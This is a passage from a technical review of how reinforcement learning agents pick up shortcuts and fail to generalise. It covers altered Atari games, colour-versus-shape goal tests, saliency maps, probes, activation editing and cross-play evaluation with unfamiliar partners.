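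The wrong rule does not always lower the score. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Similarly, Déletang and colleagues trained an agent only with a locked door, and it kept fetching the key when the door was open. It still reached the reward behind the door, so a developer would notice the habit only by looking at its route.

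### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can play it well while largely ignoring the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball's height with a slight delay, so the correlation between the two heights is above 99 per cent. An agent can therefore use the opponent's paddle to decide where to put its own.

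The researchers noticed this in agents they call SCoBots, which turn the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations such as the distances between them, and choose actions with a decision tree that people can read. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles. The opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen.

Two altered versions of the game tested whether ordinary neural-network agents use the same shortcut. In the first, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, and both the network agents and the SCoBots dropped to about the level of random play. In the second, called the lazy opponent, the opposing paddle stands still from the moment it returns the ball until the agent hits it back. The ball is as visible as before and the agent's task is the same, but an agent that copies the opponent will wait at the height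 where the opponent hit the ball and miss any ball that arrives at a different height.

Agents do not need to see the opponent to play Pong. When the researchers removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and retrained them, the new agents could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent.

### Easier versions of Atari games

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) made it possible to run such tests across many games. The games' source code is not public, so the tool overwrites a game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting ten memory cells to zero turns every car black. The tool can also change a game's colours, gameplay or reward, or remove difficulties so that an agent can learn one skill at a time. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly.

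Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used an expanded version of HackAtari to test agents on 32 variations of 17 games. They chose mostly changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same, because a lower score on a harder game might reflect only the extra difficulty. They tested PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three methods derived from DQN (C51, MDQN and i-DQN). Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and none of the variations.

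For comparison, 128 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played one altered version for another 15. The table gives average scores for six of these games in their original and altered versions.

| Game | What changed | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
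| Freeway | All the cars have stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders | The shields are three pixels further right | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo | There are no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms Pac-Man | The maze has a different layout | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

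To compare games with different scoring systems, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of random play:

change = [(altered − random in altered) − (original − random in original)] / |original − random in original|

Random play scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's margin over random play fell by 85 per cent, from 38.6 points to 5.6. People's margin rose by 55 per cent, from 5.4 points to 8.4, though they still lost heavily.

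Every kind of agent did worse on the variations overall. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and the other network agents generally lost more. People improved in 13 of those games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms Pac-Man, where it introduced a new maze. By the formula above, people lost 37 per cent of their performance in Ms Pac-Man and PPO lost 98 per cent.

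Not every change caused a large drop. IMPALA lost only about 10 per cent in Pong and did slightly better in Freeway with the cars stopped. PPO's score in Breakout rose from 391 to 413 when all the blocks were red. The study's title is also broader than its experiments support. Each agent had learned a single game in a single version, so it had never seen a car stop or a boxer change colour during training. An agent trained on several scenarios might have encountered some of these changes.

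Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels coped much better with new colours, but often failed when the gameplay changed. One PPO agent that received the objects' positions but not their colours scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its boxer was red. When the two boxers swapped starting positions, its score fell to −65, while the pixel-based agent's fell only to 57. SCoBots did best among the object-centred agents, and their performance dropped by less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that describing the world as objects helps but is not enough. A list of objects can still include one that misleads the agent, as in Pong.

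### Is the altered game just unfamiliar?

An agent may perform worse in an altered game because it copes badly with anything unfamiliar, not because it relied on a particular shortcut. The same objection applies to tests that blank an agent's inputs or rename a language-model agent's tools.

One control is to train new agents on the altered game. Delfosse and colleagues did this for nine variations in the first *HackAtari* study, with PPO and three seeds.

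| Game and change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the altered game | Trained and tested on the altered game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing, one usable arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows show that those altered games are solvable and that PPO can learn them. In the last two games, PPO scored zero even after training on the altered version, although people averaged 12,200 and 50,000. An agent's score of zero in these two games is weak evidence of a shortcut, because PPO may be unable to find the route to the top.

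In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. When the monkeys are removed, these agents have nothing to punch and have never learned to climb. The original reward favoured punching, so the failure is at least partly due to the reward. A fair altered scenario has to preserve the agent's way of earning rewards as well as the designer's intended task.

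The human results show that most of these changes do not confuse a player who understands the game. But people always played the altered version second, so some of their improvement may come from practice. The sample instruction page for Freeway also told players that all the cars had stopped, information the agents did not receive. People also know from everyday life that a stationary car is easier to avoid than a moving one. These advantages make the human gains less impressive, but they do not explain why the agents' scores collapsed.

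Both controls show that the altered game can be played well, but they don't show why a particular agent fails at it. A more direct control is to make a second change that is just as unfamiliar to the agent but leaves the suspected cue intact. In the red and blue maze, the developer could give the floor a new pattern. If the agent still reaches the goal on the patterned floor but turns the wrong way when the goal moves, unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the wrong turn.

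An agent's errors can also show whether it is following a shortcut or is confused. In Pong, an agent that copies the lazy opponent should keep its paddle near the opponent's height, while a confused one should miss in no particular pattern. Scores alone do not distinguish the two, so the developer should also record the paddle's position. It is clearer that the CoinRun agents were not confused, because they kept jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies on their way past the coin.

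### One method, a hundred different agents

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 episodes, which suggests that it had learned the goal's colour rather than its shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated whether this conclusion holds.

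They first found an unintended difference between the two objects. The agent sees a shrunken picture, in which lines disappeared about half the time but gems only about 20 per cent. They redrew the objects and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut a training run from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes. They could then train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and test each on the same 1,000 held-out levels.

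They measured preference and skill separately. Preference was the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. They measured skill by average episode length, about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80 per cent of episodes as a full preference for it.

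Most of the agents stayed skilful and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. Depending on the seed, a developer who had trained only one agent could have concluded either that this method teaches agents to choose by colour or that it teaches them to choose by shape.

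This happens because the picture reaches the network as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find the yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the red grid will have trouble seeing a green line and will go to the yellow gem, while one that relies on the green grid can see both. When the researchers offered agents a red line and a green line on plain black backgrounds, those that had a preference were split roughly evenly. This preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how agents chose between the red line and the yellow gem.

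Some rules appear in so few training runs that a developer can easily miss them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them with 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 500 produces an unusual rule, a developer who trains 100 agents has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.18. A developer who trains five agents has a 59 per cent chance of missing even a rule that appears in one run in ten.

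Testing agents trained with many seeds shows which rules a training method tends to produce, but the one agent the developer deploys could have learned a different rule. That agent needs its own altered-scenario tests, and so does any replacement trained with a new seed.

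## Can shortcuts be found by looking inside the network?

Altered scenarios and ablations can show that an agent relies on a cue, but the developer usually has to suspect the cue first. Looking inside the network is one way to find cues to test. Each layer turns the observation into a new set of numbers, called activations, and the last layer turns these into action probabilities. A developer can map which parts of the observation affect the output, train a classifier to identify the scenario from the activations, or change the activations and see how the agent behaves.

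### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's observation in which brighter areas have more influence on the output. It can be made by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the agent's preferences between actions change. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two other approaches. One calculates gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. The other uses attention, a mechanism in some networks that weights different regions of the image.

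A map made by blurring is a series of small ablations, so it has the same weakness. The game would never produce the blurred image. The map also shows only where the influence comes from. It could look the same whether an agent responds to an enemy to avoid it or because the enemy's position indicates how far the level has progressed.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used these maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers in a pool of 90. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

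They then tested three explanations, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects and change the score directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that explained the brightness, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the researchers shifted the bricks left and grew brighter when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

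The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have been taking a shortcut by using the score to look up its next move. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards changed in every case, usually because it died early, and random numbers and resets clearly harmed its performance. The score's brightness therefore reflected a real dependence, although some of the harm may have come from the unfamiliar displays. But the score stayed about equally bright under every change, so its brightness did not indicate how badly the agent would play.

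In the third test, enemies seemed brighter when they were close to the player, suggesting that the agent was watching for collisions. But the researchers found no consistent relationship between brightness and distance over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on their brightness. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot explain behaviour by themselves. They tested only one training algorithm and two games, but the maps' limitations are not specific to that algorithm or those games.

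Recent work tries to make the maps easier to check. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks them numerically during training. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that researchers cannot check a map against a network's true reasons, because those reasons are unknown. It offers a version of the Atari console, with fully known workings, for testing explanation methods.

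### Probing for the level

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations. To probe for the level, the developer runs the trained agent in its training levels, records the activations at one layer and trains the probe to predict which level they came from. The agent's weights do not change. The developer then tests the probe on separate episodes to check that it has not just memorised its examples.

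Garcin and colleagues applied a linear probe to PPO agents that had trained on 200 levels of a Procgen game. The probe could only add up the activations from a single time step with fixed weights, but it identified the level correctly 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 35 per cent when training had favoured levels on which the agent predicted returns badly, and 19 per cent when training had favoured levels that were hard to identify.

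The probe's predictions also provide an estimate of the mutual information between the level i and the activations h:

I ≈ H(i) + average of ln p(i | h)

where p(i | h) is the probability that the probe assigns to the correct level. With 200 equally likely levels, H(i) is 5.3 nats. If the probe always assigns the correct level a probability of 0.5, the average logarithm is −0.7 and the estimate is 4.6 nats. If it assigns every level a probability of 1/200, the estimate is 0. A better probe might extract more information, so a low estimate may only mean that the probe is weak.

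This estimate of level information correlated with the generalisation gap across Procgen games. It requires no held-out levels, so a developer can calculate it even when every available level is used for training.

### Level information in the actor and the critic

The network that chooses actions is often called the actor, and the one that predicts returns the critic. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* compared agents that have separate actor and critic networks to agents whose actor and critic share their first layers. It measured four kinds of information in the activations. In the table, Z is the set of activations at one time step and Z′ the set at the next. The percentages show how each measure changed on Procgen when PPO used separate networks instead of a shared one.

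| Measure | What a high value means | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z; L) | The activations reveal the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z; V) | The activations reveal the return still to come | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z, Z′); A) | Two successive sets of activations reveal the action taken between them | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z; Z′) | One set of activations helps predict the next | −96% | +324% |

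The study estimated these quantities by measuring how close sets of activations were to their nearest neighbours, rather than by training a classifier. For example, if neighbouring sets usually come from the same level, the activations contain a lot of information about the level.

The study illustrates the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor only needs to detect whether it is defective. The critic must also predict future rewards, which depend on the number of parts remaining, and this number differs between levels. But if some levels have more defective parts than others, even an ideal actor may reveal something about the level through how often it rejects parts.

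The researchers tested PPO and two related algorithms on the 16 Procgen games and on four simulated robot-control tasks with distracting videos playing over the picture. The actor and critic specialised in different information in both benchmarks. With PPO on Procgen, separate networks for the actor and critic scored better than a shared network on both training and new levels, and they also beat a shared network with four times as many parameters. This fits the idea that level information in the actor harms generalisation.

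But an actor can retain a lot of level information and still generalise well, as happened with phasic policy gradient (PPG), one of the other algorithms in the study. PPG periodically trains the actor's network to predict returns from a large, varied batch of past episodes. Its actors retained about 76 per cent of the level information available in their observations, compared with 52 per cent for PPO's, yet PPG performed better. The study attributes the improvement to the varied batches helping the actor learn features that hold across levels.

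### Information the policy may not use

A probe can detect information that the policy doesn't use. In the red and blue maze, a network that follows "go to the goal" may still encode wall colour, because it has to detect the walls to avoid them. A probe could identify the scenario from that colour or from the side the goal is on.

The developer can find out which feature the probe uses by training it on the two original scenarios and then applying it to a red maze with the goal on the right. If it predicts scenario A, it is using wall colour, and if it predicts scenario B, it is using the goal's side. Probing a network with random weights is also useful, because even an untrained network preserves much of the information in its input. When there are only two scenarios and they look very different, a probe will be able to tell them apart in almost any network.

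Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to tell missing information from misused information. They divide the network into a recognition part ρ, which turns the image into activations, and a decision part π, which turns the activations into actions. They then divide the agent's shortfall from the best possible return, V*, into two:

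recognition regret = V* − best return achievable with ρ

decision regret = best return achievable with ρ − the agent's return

The rule "red means left" averages 0.5 over the four combinations of wall colour and goal position, and the best possible score is 1.0. If the activations contain only wall colour, no decision part can average more than 0.5, so the recognition regret is 0.5 and the decision regret is 0. If they also contain the goal's position, a better decision part could score 1.0, so the recognition regret is 0 and the decision regret is 0.5. A developer can estimate which case holds by freezing the early layers and training new final layers on all four combinations.

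### Redirecting an agent in a maze

Changing the activations tests more directly whether a policy uses a feature. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this with one of the cheese-seeking agents described earlier. During training, the cheese had always been within a 5 × 5 region in the top-right corner. The researchers also tested the agent in about 5,200 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. The agent reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them, so it did not consistently follow either "go to the cheese" or "go to the corner". Whether it reached the cheese could be predicted with 82 per cent accuracy from three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the corner.

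One layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids called channels, each of which roughly matches the layout of the maze. By inspecting the activations, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. This shows that the policy uses the cheese's position in these channels, although the 11 per cent suggests that they also carry some other information.

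The researchers could redirect the agent by setting a single activation to a high value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

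Another edit used the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A developer who had only added it might have wrongly concluded that the agent did not use the feature.

### Making an agent blind to buzzsaws

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a PPO agent that played CoinRun. They measured how activations in a hidden layer affected its value predictions and grouped them into features that responded to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and other objects. To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the weights of the next layer to remove it from the activations:

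h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

Here h is the list of activations at one position in the image, and v is the pattern of activations that represents a buzzsaw. The formula removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged.

Before the edit, the agent failed 0.37 per cent of 10,000 levels by hitting a buzzsaw. Afterwards it failed 12.76 per cent that way, while its failures due to enemies hardly changed, so the agent had relied on the feature to avoid buzzsaws. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.2 per cent of levels by hitting them, so the edited agent must still have had some other way to detect buzzsaws.

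The agent also had a feature that responded to coins and raised its value prediction. Yet when researchers later moved the coin in a slightly different version of the game, the agent generally ignored it, like the CoinRun agents described earlier. In ordinary levels, seeing the coin means that the end is near, so a coin feature can help predict returns even if the policy doesn't use it to find the coin.

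Hilton and colleagues found understandable features only in agents trained on many levels. Their diversity hypothesis is that such features tend to arise if, and only if, the training levels vary enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun levels, for instance, differ in how objects are arranged, and most of the features they could understand were object detectors. To test this, they varied the number of training levels, training two agents for each number, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The table gives the averages.

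| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged understandable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. They also stopped once the trend seemed clear, and they call the hypothesis "highly unproven". If it is right, networks will be hardest to understand when training has little variety, which is also when shortcuts are most likely. In one agent trained on 100 levels, the features focused on irrelevant background objects, and the value prediction rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent had memorised how many steps remained.

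### Choosing which cue to test next

Inspection is most useful when there are too many possible cues to test one by one. Few developers would think to change the score display in Amidar, but the saliency map highlighted it. The features of the CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels suggest changing the background before changing the enemies.

Unexpected jumps in the value prediction can also suggest tests. Hilton and colleagues searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than their main agent predicted. In one case, the agent's estimated chance of success rose from 95 to 98 per cent because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The jump was too brief to affect its behaviour, but a developer could put similar shapes in other levels to see whether they ever make the agent act wrongly.

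Behavioural tests are still necessary even if inspection reveals no suspicious feature, because a shortcut could go unnoticed. The edited CoinRun agent, for example, could still detect buzzsaws by some means the researchers had not found.

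## Has the agent learned the task, or only its training partners and opponents?

When several agents act in the same world, each agent's scenario includes the others. The result of an action depends on what they do, so replacing a teammate can change the problem as much as moving a wall. An agent that always trains with the same partners or opponents may come to depend on how they behave, and this will not show in its score until it meets players who behave differently.

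### Conventions that work with only one partner

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with partners that learn alongside it, so it may learn to succeed only with those partners. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this risk with a small game called Dual Destination. A red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. In one training run, the red agent might learn to go up and the blue agent to go down, while in another they learn the reverse. Each pair plays perfectly together. But if the red agent from the first run plays with the blue agent from the second, both go up and neither earns the reward.

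Self-play scores cannot show this, because the two conventions earn the same score. The usual check is cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. Jha and colleagues' self-play agents did badly in cross-play even on the one map they had trained on.

The failure resembles the policy confounding described earlier. During training, the agent can predict where its partner will go from its own colour, so it doesn't need to watch the partner. Once two partners have found a convention that works, neither gains by switching alone. In competitive games, opponents that are still learning keep exploiting predictable play, so an agent has to vary its strategy. A fixed opponent, like the built-in program in SMAC, doesn't adapt, so the agent doesn't have to vary its strategy and can learn to exploit weaknesses that other opponents don't have.

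### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard way to test agents with unfamiliar players in a familiar physical world.

The test starts from a substrate, which is the physical game: the map, the objects, the rules and the number of players. In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, which grow poorly if nobody cleans a nearby river. Developers can train agents on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like. During training, they may give agents information that the test will withhold, such as the other players' observations. The trained agents are called the focal population.

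The testers separately train a background population of bots, which the focal agents never meet in training. They give the bots special rewards to produce particular styles of play, and sometimes use a short program to switch between learned behaviours. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only when other players are cleaning.

A test scenario combines the substrate with background bots in some of the player slots. The testers fill each remaining slot with a randomly drawn focal agent, so a team cannot count on having one particular member for each job. The focal agents do not learn any further during the test. There are three types of test:

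| Type | Players | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | Mostly focal agents, with a few bots | Whether a group copes with a minority of strangers |
| Visitor | Mostly bots, with a few focal agents | Whether an agent can fit in with other players' conventions |
| Universalisation | Copies of one focal agent, with no bots | What happens if everyone behaves like this agent |

The score is the average return of the focal players alone:

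score = (1/m) × Σ over focal players i of E(Gᵢ)

Here m is the number of focal players and Gᵢ is the return of player i. Leibo and colleagues then rescale the scores much as described earlier, but with 0 for the worst agent in the comparison and 1 for the best. The worst is often an agent that acts at random, and the best is often an "exploiter", a specialist trained directly on the test scenario. Suppose three focal agents earn 10, 12 and 14 in a game with five bots, an average of 12. If random play earns 2 and the exploiter earns 22, the rescaled score is (12 − 2) / (22 − 2) = 0.5.

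The exploiter is not always the best agent. In some competitive games the bots were too strong for exploiters to learn against, and in Clean Up the exploiters did poorly because they were selfish. A score of 1 therefore means only that no other agent in the comparison did better.

### Good with each other, poor with strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained three algorithms on 21 substrates and tested them in about 85 scenarios. Except in purely competitive games, they also trained a prosocial version of each algorithm, in which the players shared their rewards. In Stag Hunt, cooperation pays off but is risky because the partner may not cooperate. The prosocial versions of two algorithms, A3C and OPRE, did about as well with their training partners as the ordinary versions did with theirs, but with unfamiliar players they scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so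 uncooperative bots could exploit them.

This failure shows that the agents depended on cooperative partners, but they may have lacked a skill they never had a chance to learn rather than learned a shortcut. Testing them with unfamiliar bots that do cooperate would help distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that fails with those bots too probably relies on its partners' particular habits. Prosocial training did have an advantage in Clean Up, which only prosocial agents learned to play significantly better than at random.

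The universalisation test, in which copies of one agent fill every slot, revealed another kind of dependence. In a game about chemical reactions, OPRE agents did well in training and in the other tests but poorly in this one. Some had specialised in part of the task and relied on other agents for the rest. In two cooking games, by contrast, no agent beat random play even in training, so low test scores there are not evidence of overfitting to partners.

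*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 test scenarios. It also added roles, which let players in one game have different observations and actions. Developers do not know in advance which roles a test will use. Agents have unlimited access to the substrate in training, so a good score is evidence that they can handle new players but does not test whether they can handle new maps.

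### How well agents cooperate with strangers now

Much of the recent work uses Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the version from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate and serve the soup for 20 points. *OvercookedV2* (2025) adds layouts in which the cooks cannot see everything.

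An agent may fail with a new partner because the partner leads it into situations it never encountered in training, not because their conventions clash. *OvercookedV2* therefore also includes agents trained on a wider range of situations. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares the published results with those of policies that language models wrote as programs. The table gives average scores in self-play and then in cross-play for three of the six layouts.

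| Method | Demo Cook Simple | Grounded Coordination Simple | Test-time Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 → 36 | 154 → −55 | 194 → −30 |
| Self-play with wider coverage | 170 → 112 | 156 → −17 | 137 → −12 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198 → 191 | 138 → 137 | 214 → 177 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 → 196 | 134 → 134 | 231 → 218 |

Wider coverage greatly improved cross-play in the first layout, but scores in the other two stayed below zero, so unfamiliar situations seem to explain only part of the problem. The cross-play scores of both kinds of trained agent also varied widely between pairs.

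Each language model was instructed to write a program that would cooperate with independently written programs, and had two hours to write it, test it in self-play and revise it. The programs had the best cross-play scores on all six layouts. The models wrote the policies as code, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning has overcome the problem. Shared knowledge from the models' training may also have led separate runs to choose similar conventions. Familiarity with the published layouts is unlikely to fully explain the results, because the programs also cooperated well on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed, where self-play agents' scores dropped from 90 to 31 and from 80 to 36.

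Good cross-play scores can be misleading when all the agents come from the same training method, because every run may arrive at the same convention. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained with a version of PPO that encourages more random actions averaged 24.4 points with agents from other runs, almost the same as in self-play. With a bot that follows conventions used by human players, they averaged 4.4. The bot scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with the bot, and 20.3 when the model had a written description of the conventions. A cross-play test should therefore include partners from other training methods and, if the agent is meant to work with people, human players.

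### Crossing partners with maps

If a new scenario has both a new map and new players, you can't tell from a low score which one caused it. In *Universal Policies to Learn Them All*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2019) trained teams of bodyguards to shield a VIP from bystanders in four scenarios. In a street scenario, a team trained at a red-carpet event, where most bystanders stay behind a line, let through a threat of 2.64, while a team trained in the street let through only 0.31. But the two scenarios differ in both layout and how bystanders move, so the red-carpet team could have depended on either. Testing it with street bystanders in the red-carpet layout, and with red-carpet bystanders in the street layout, would help separate the two.

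The developer can cross the two factors by testing an agent with familiar and new partners on familiar and new maps. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | Familiar map | New map |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | 90 | 80 |
| New partner | 50 | 10 |

A new partner alone lowers the score by 40 points, and a new map alone lowers it by 10. If the two effects added up, changing both would lower the score by 50 points, to 40. The actual score is 10, so the combination lowers it by another 30 points. The agent might, for example, be able to adapt to a new partner only on a map it trained on.

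Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used this design in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Every method did well with familiar partners and familiar goal locations. Agents trained on fixed goal locations failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with varied partners. Agents trained in self-play with many goal locations coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. Only agents trained with both varied partners and varied locations did well in all four cases. With new partners and new locations, they scored about twice as much as the self-play agents trained on many locations.

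Jha and colleagues had found that varied maps could be enough. Their agents trained in self-play on many versions of Dual Destination, then scored 0.93 with new partners on a held-out map, where a perfect player would score about 0.96. The two results may differ because some conventions still work when the map changes. For instance, "go to the goal further left" works wherever the goals are, so varying their locations would not discourage it. Varying partners did not make up for a lack of varied maps in Jha and colleagues' Overcooked experiments either, where two methods that vary the partner's behaviour in a single kitchen scored zero in all 100 new kitchens.

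Testing familiar and new partners on both familiar and new maps requires partners that can play on every map. A self-play agent's familiar partner is a copy of itself, which may play just as badly on a new map, so the pair's failure doesn't show that the agent would fail with a competent partner. New partners should also be about as skilled as the familiar ones.

The other players can raise an agent's score too. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) studied a game in which apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby. The highest-scoring agents had trained on just one level but were playing with five agents trained on 10,000 levels. Perhaps the better-trained agents left more apples for them. A fair comparison therefore gives every agent under test the same set of partners.

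McKee and colleagues also varied the number of training partners while keeping the training levels the same. Agents trained in larger groups did better in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, but group size made no significant difference in the apple game or in a traffic game. Developers therefore cannot assume that results about partners in one game will hold in another.

### Larger teams and new warehouses

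The number of teammates can also change. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on recorded episodes from several scenarios, without a scenario identifier, and tested them on held-out ones. In one of their four environments, a warehouse where robots fetch shelves, policies trained on several warehouses scored on average 5.4 times as much in the held-out warehouses as policies trained on one. The average improvement across the four environments was 3.2-fold. Adding recordings from the same warehouses improved training scores but made little difference to held-out scores.

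The network has a slot for each robot and chooses their actions one after another. Small teams leave some slots empty. If robots always filled the same slots, the network could learn to assign jobs by slot number instead of by what each robot observes, and it would get little practice with the slots needed for larger teams. Hidaoui and colleagues therefore shuffle the full and empty slots at every training update. They also mask the empty slots, so that these do not contribute to the training error. When the researchers removed shuffling and masking together, scores in the held-out warehouses fell by about 16 per cent. This result does not show how much each one contributes.

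The held-out warehouses test larger teams more thoroughly than new layouts. Training used teams of two to eight robots, and all 12 held-out warehouses had 16 or 32. Seven kept a layout from training and five had a new one. Every new layout was paired with a larger team, so the effect of layout alone is unknown.

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a policy can do in a new scenario than the best possible policy there:

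shortfall ≤ ε + 2Ld

Here ε is an upper bound on the policy's shortfall in its training scenarios, and d is the distance from the new scenario to the nearest training one, measured by how much their rewards and the results of actions differ. L limits how quickly any policy's return can change with that distance. The factor of 2 is there because the returns of both the trained policy and the best one can change. More varied training scenarios can reduce d.

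For a single agent, a partner with opposite habits can make d large even on a familiar map, because the same action has different results. The experiments did not test this, since one network controlled the whole team. Replacing half the robots with robots from a separate training run would show whether the policy can work with partners it did not train with.

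## How would these tests be applied to one multi-scenario agent?

The wildfire coordinator trained by Çetinkaya and colleagues is a useful case for combining these tests. It learned two scenarios at once, it receives a scenario identifier, and about half of its other inputs are map coordinates. The researchers also tested it in a region it had never encountered. They did not report an ablation of the identifier or the coordinates, so it is unclear whether the coordinator relies on either to recognise a region.

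### The firefighting task

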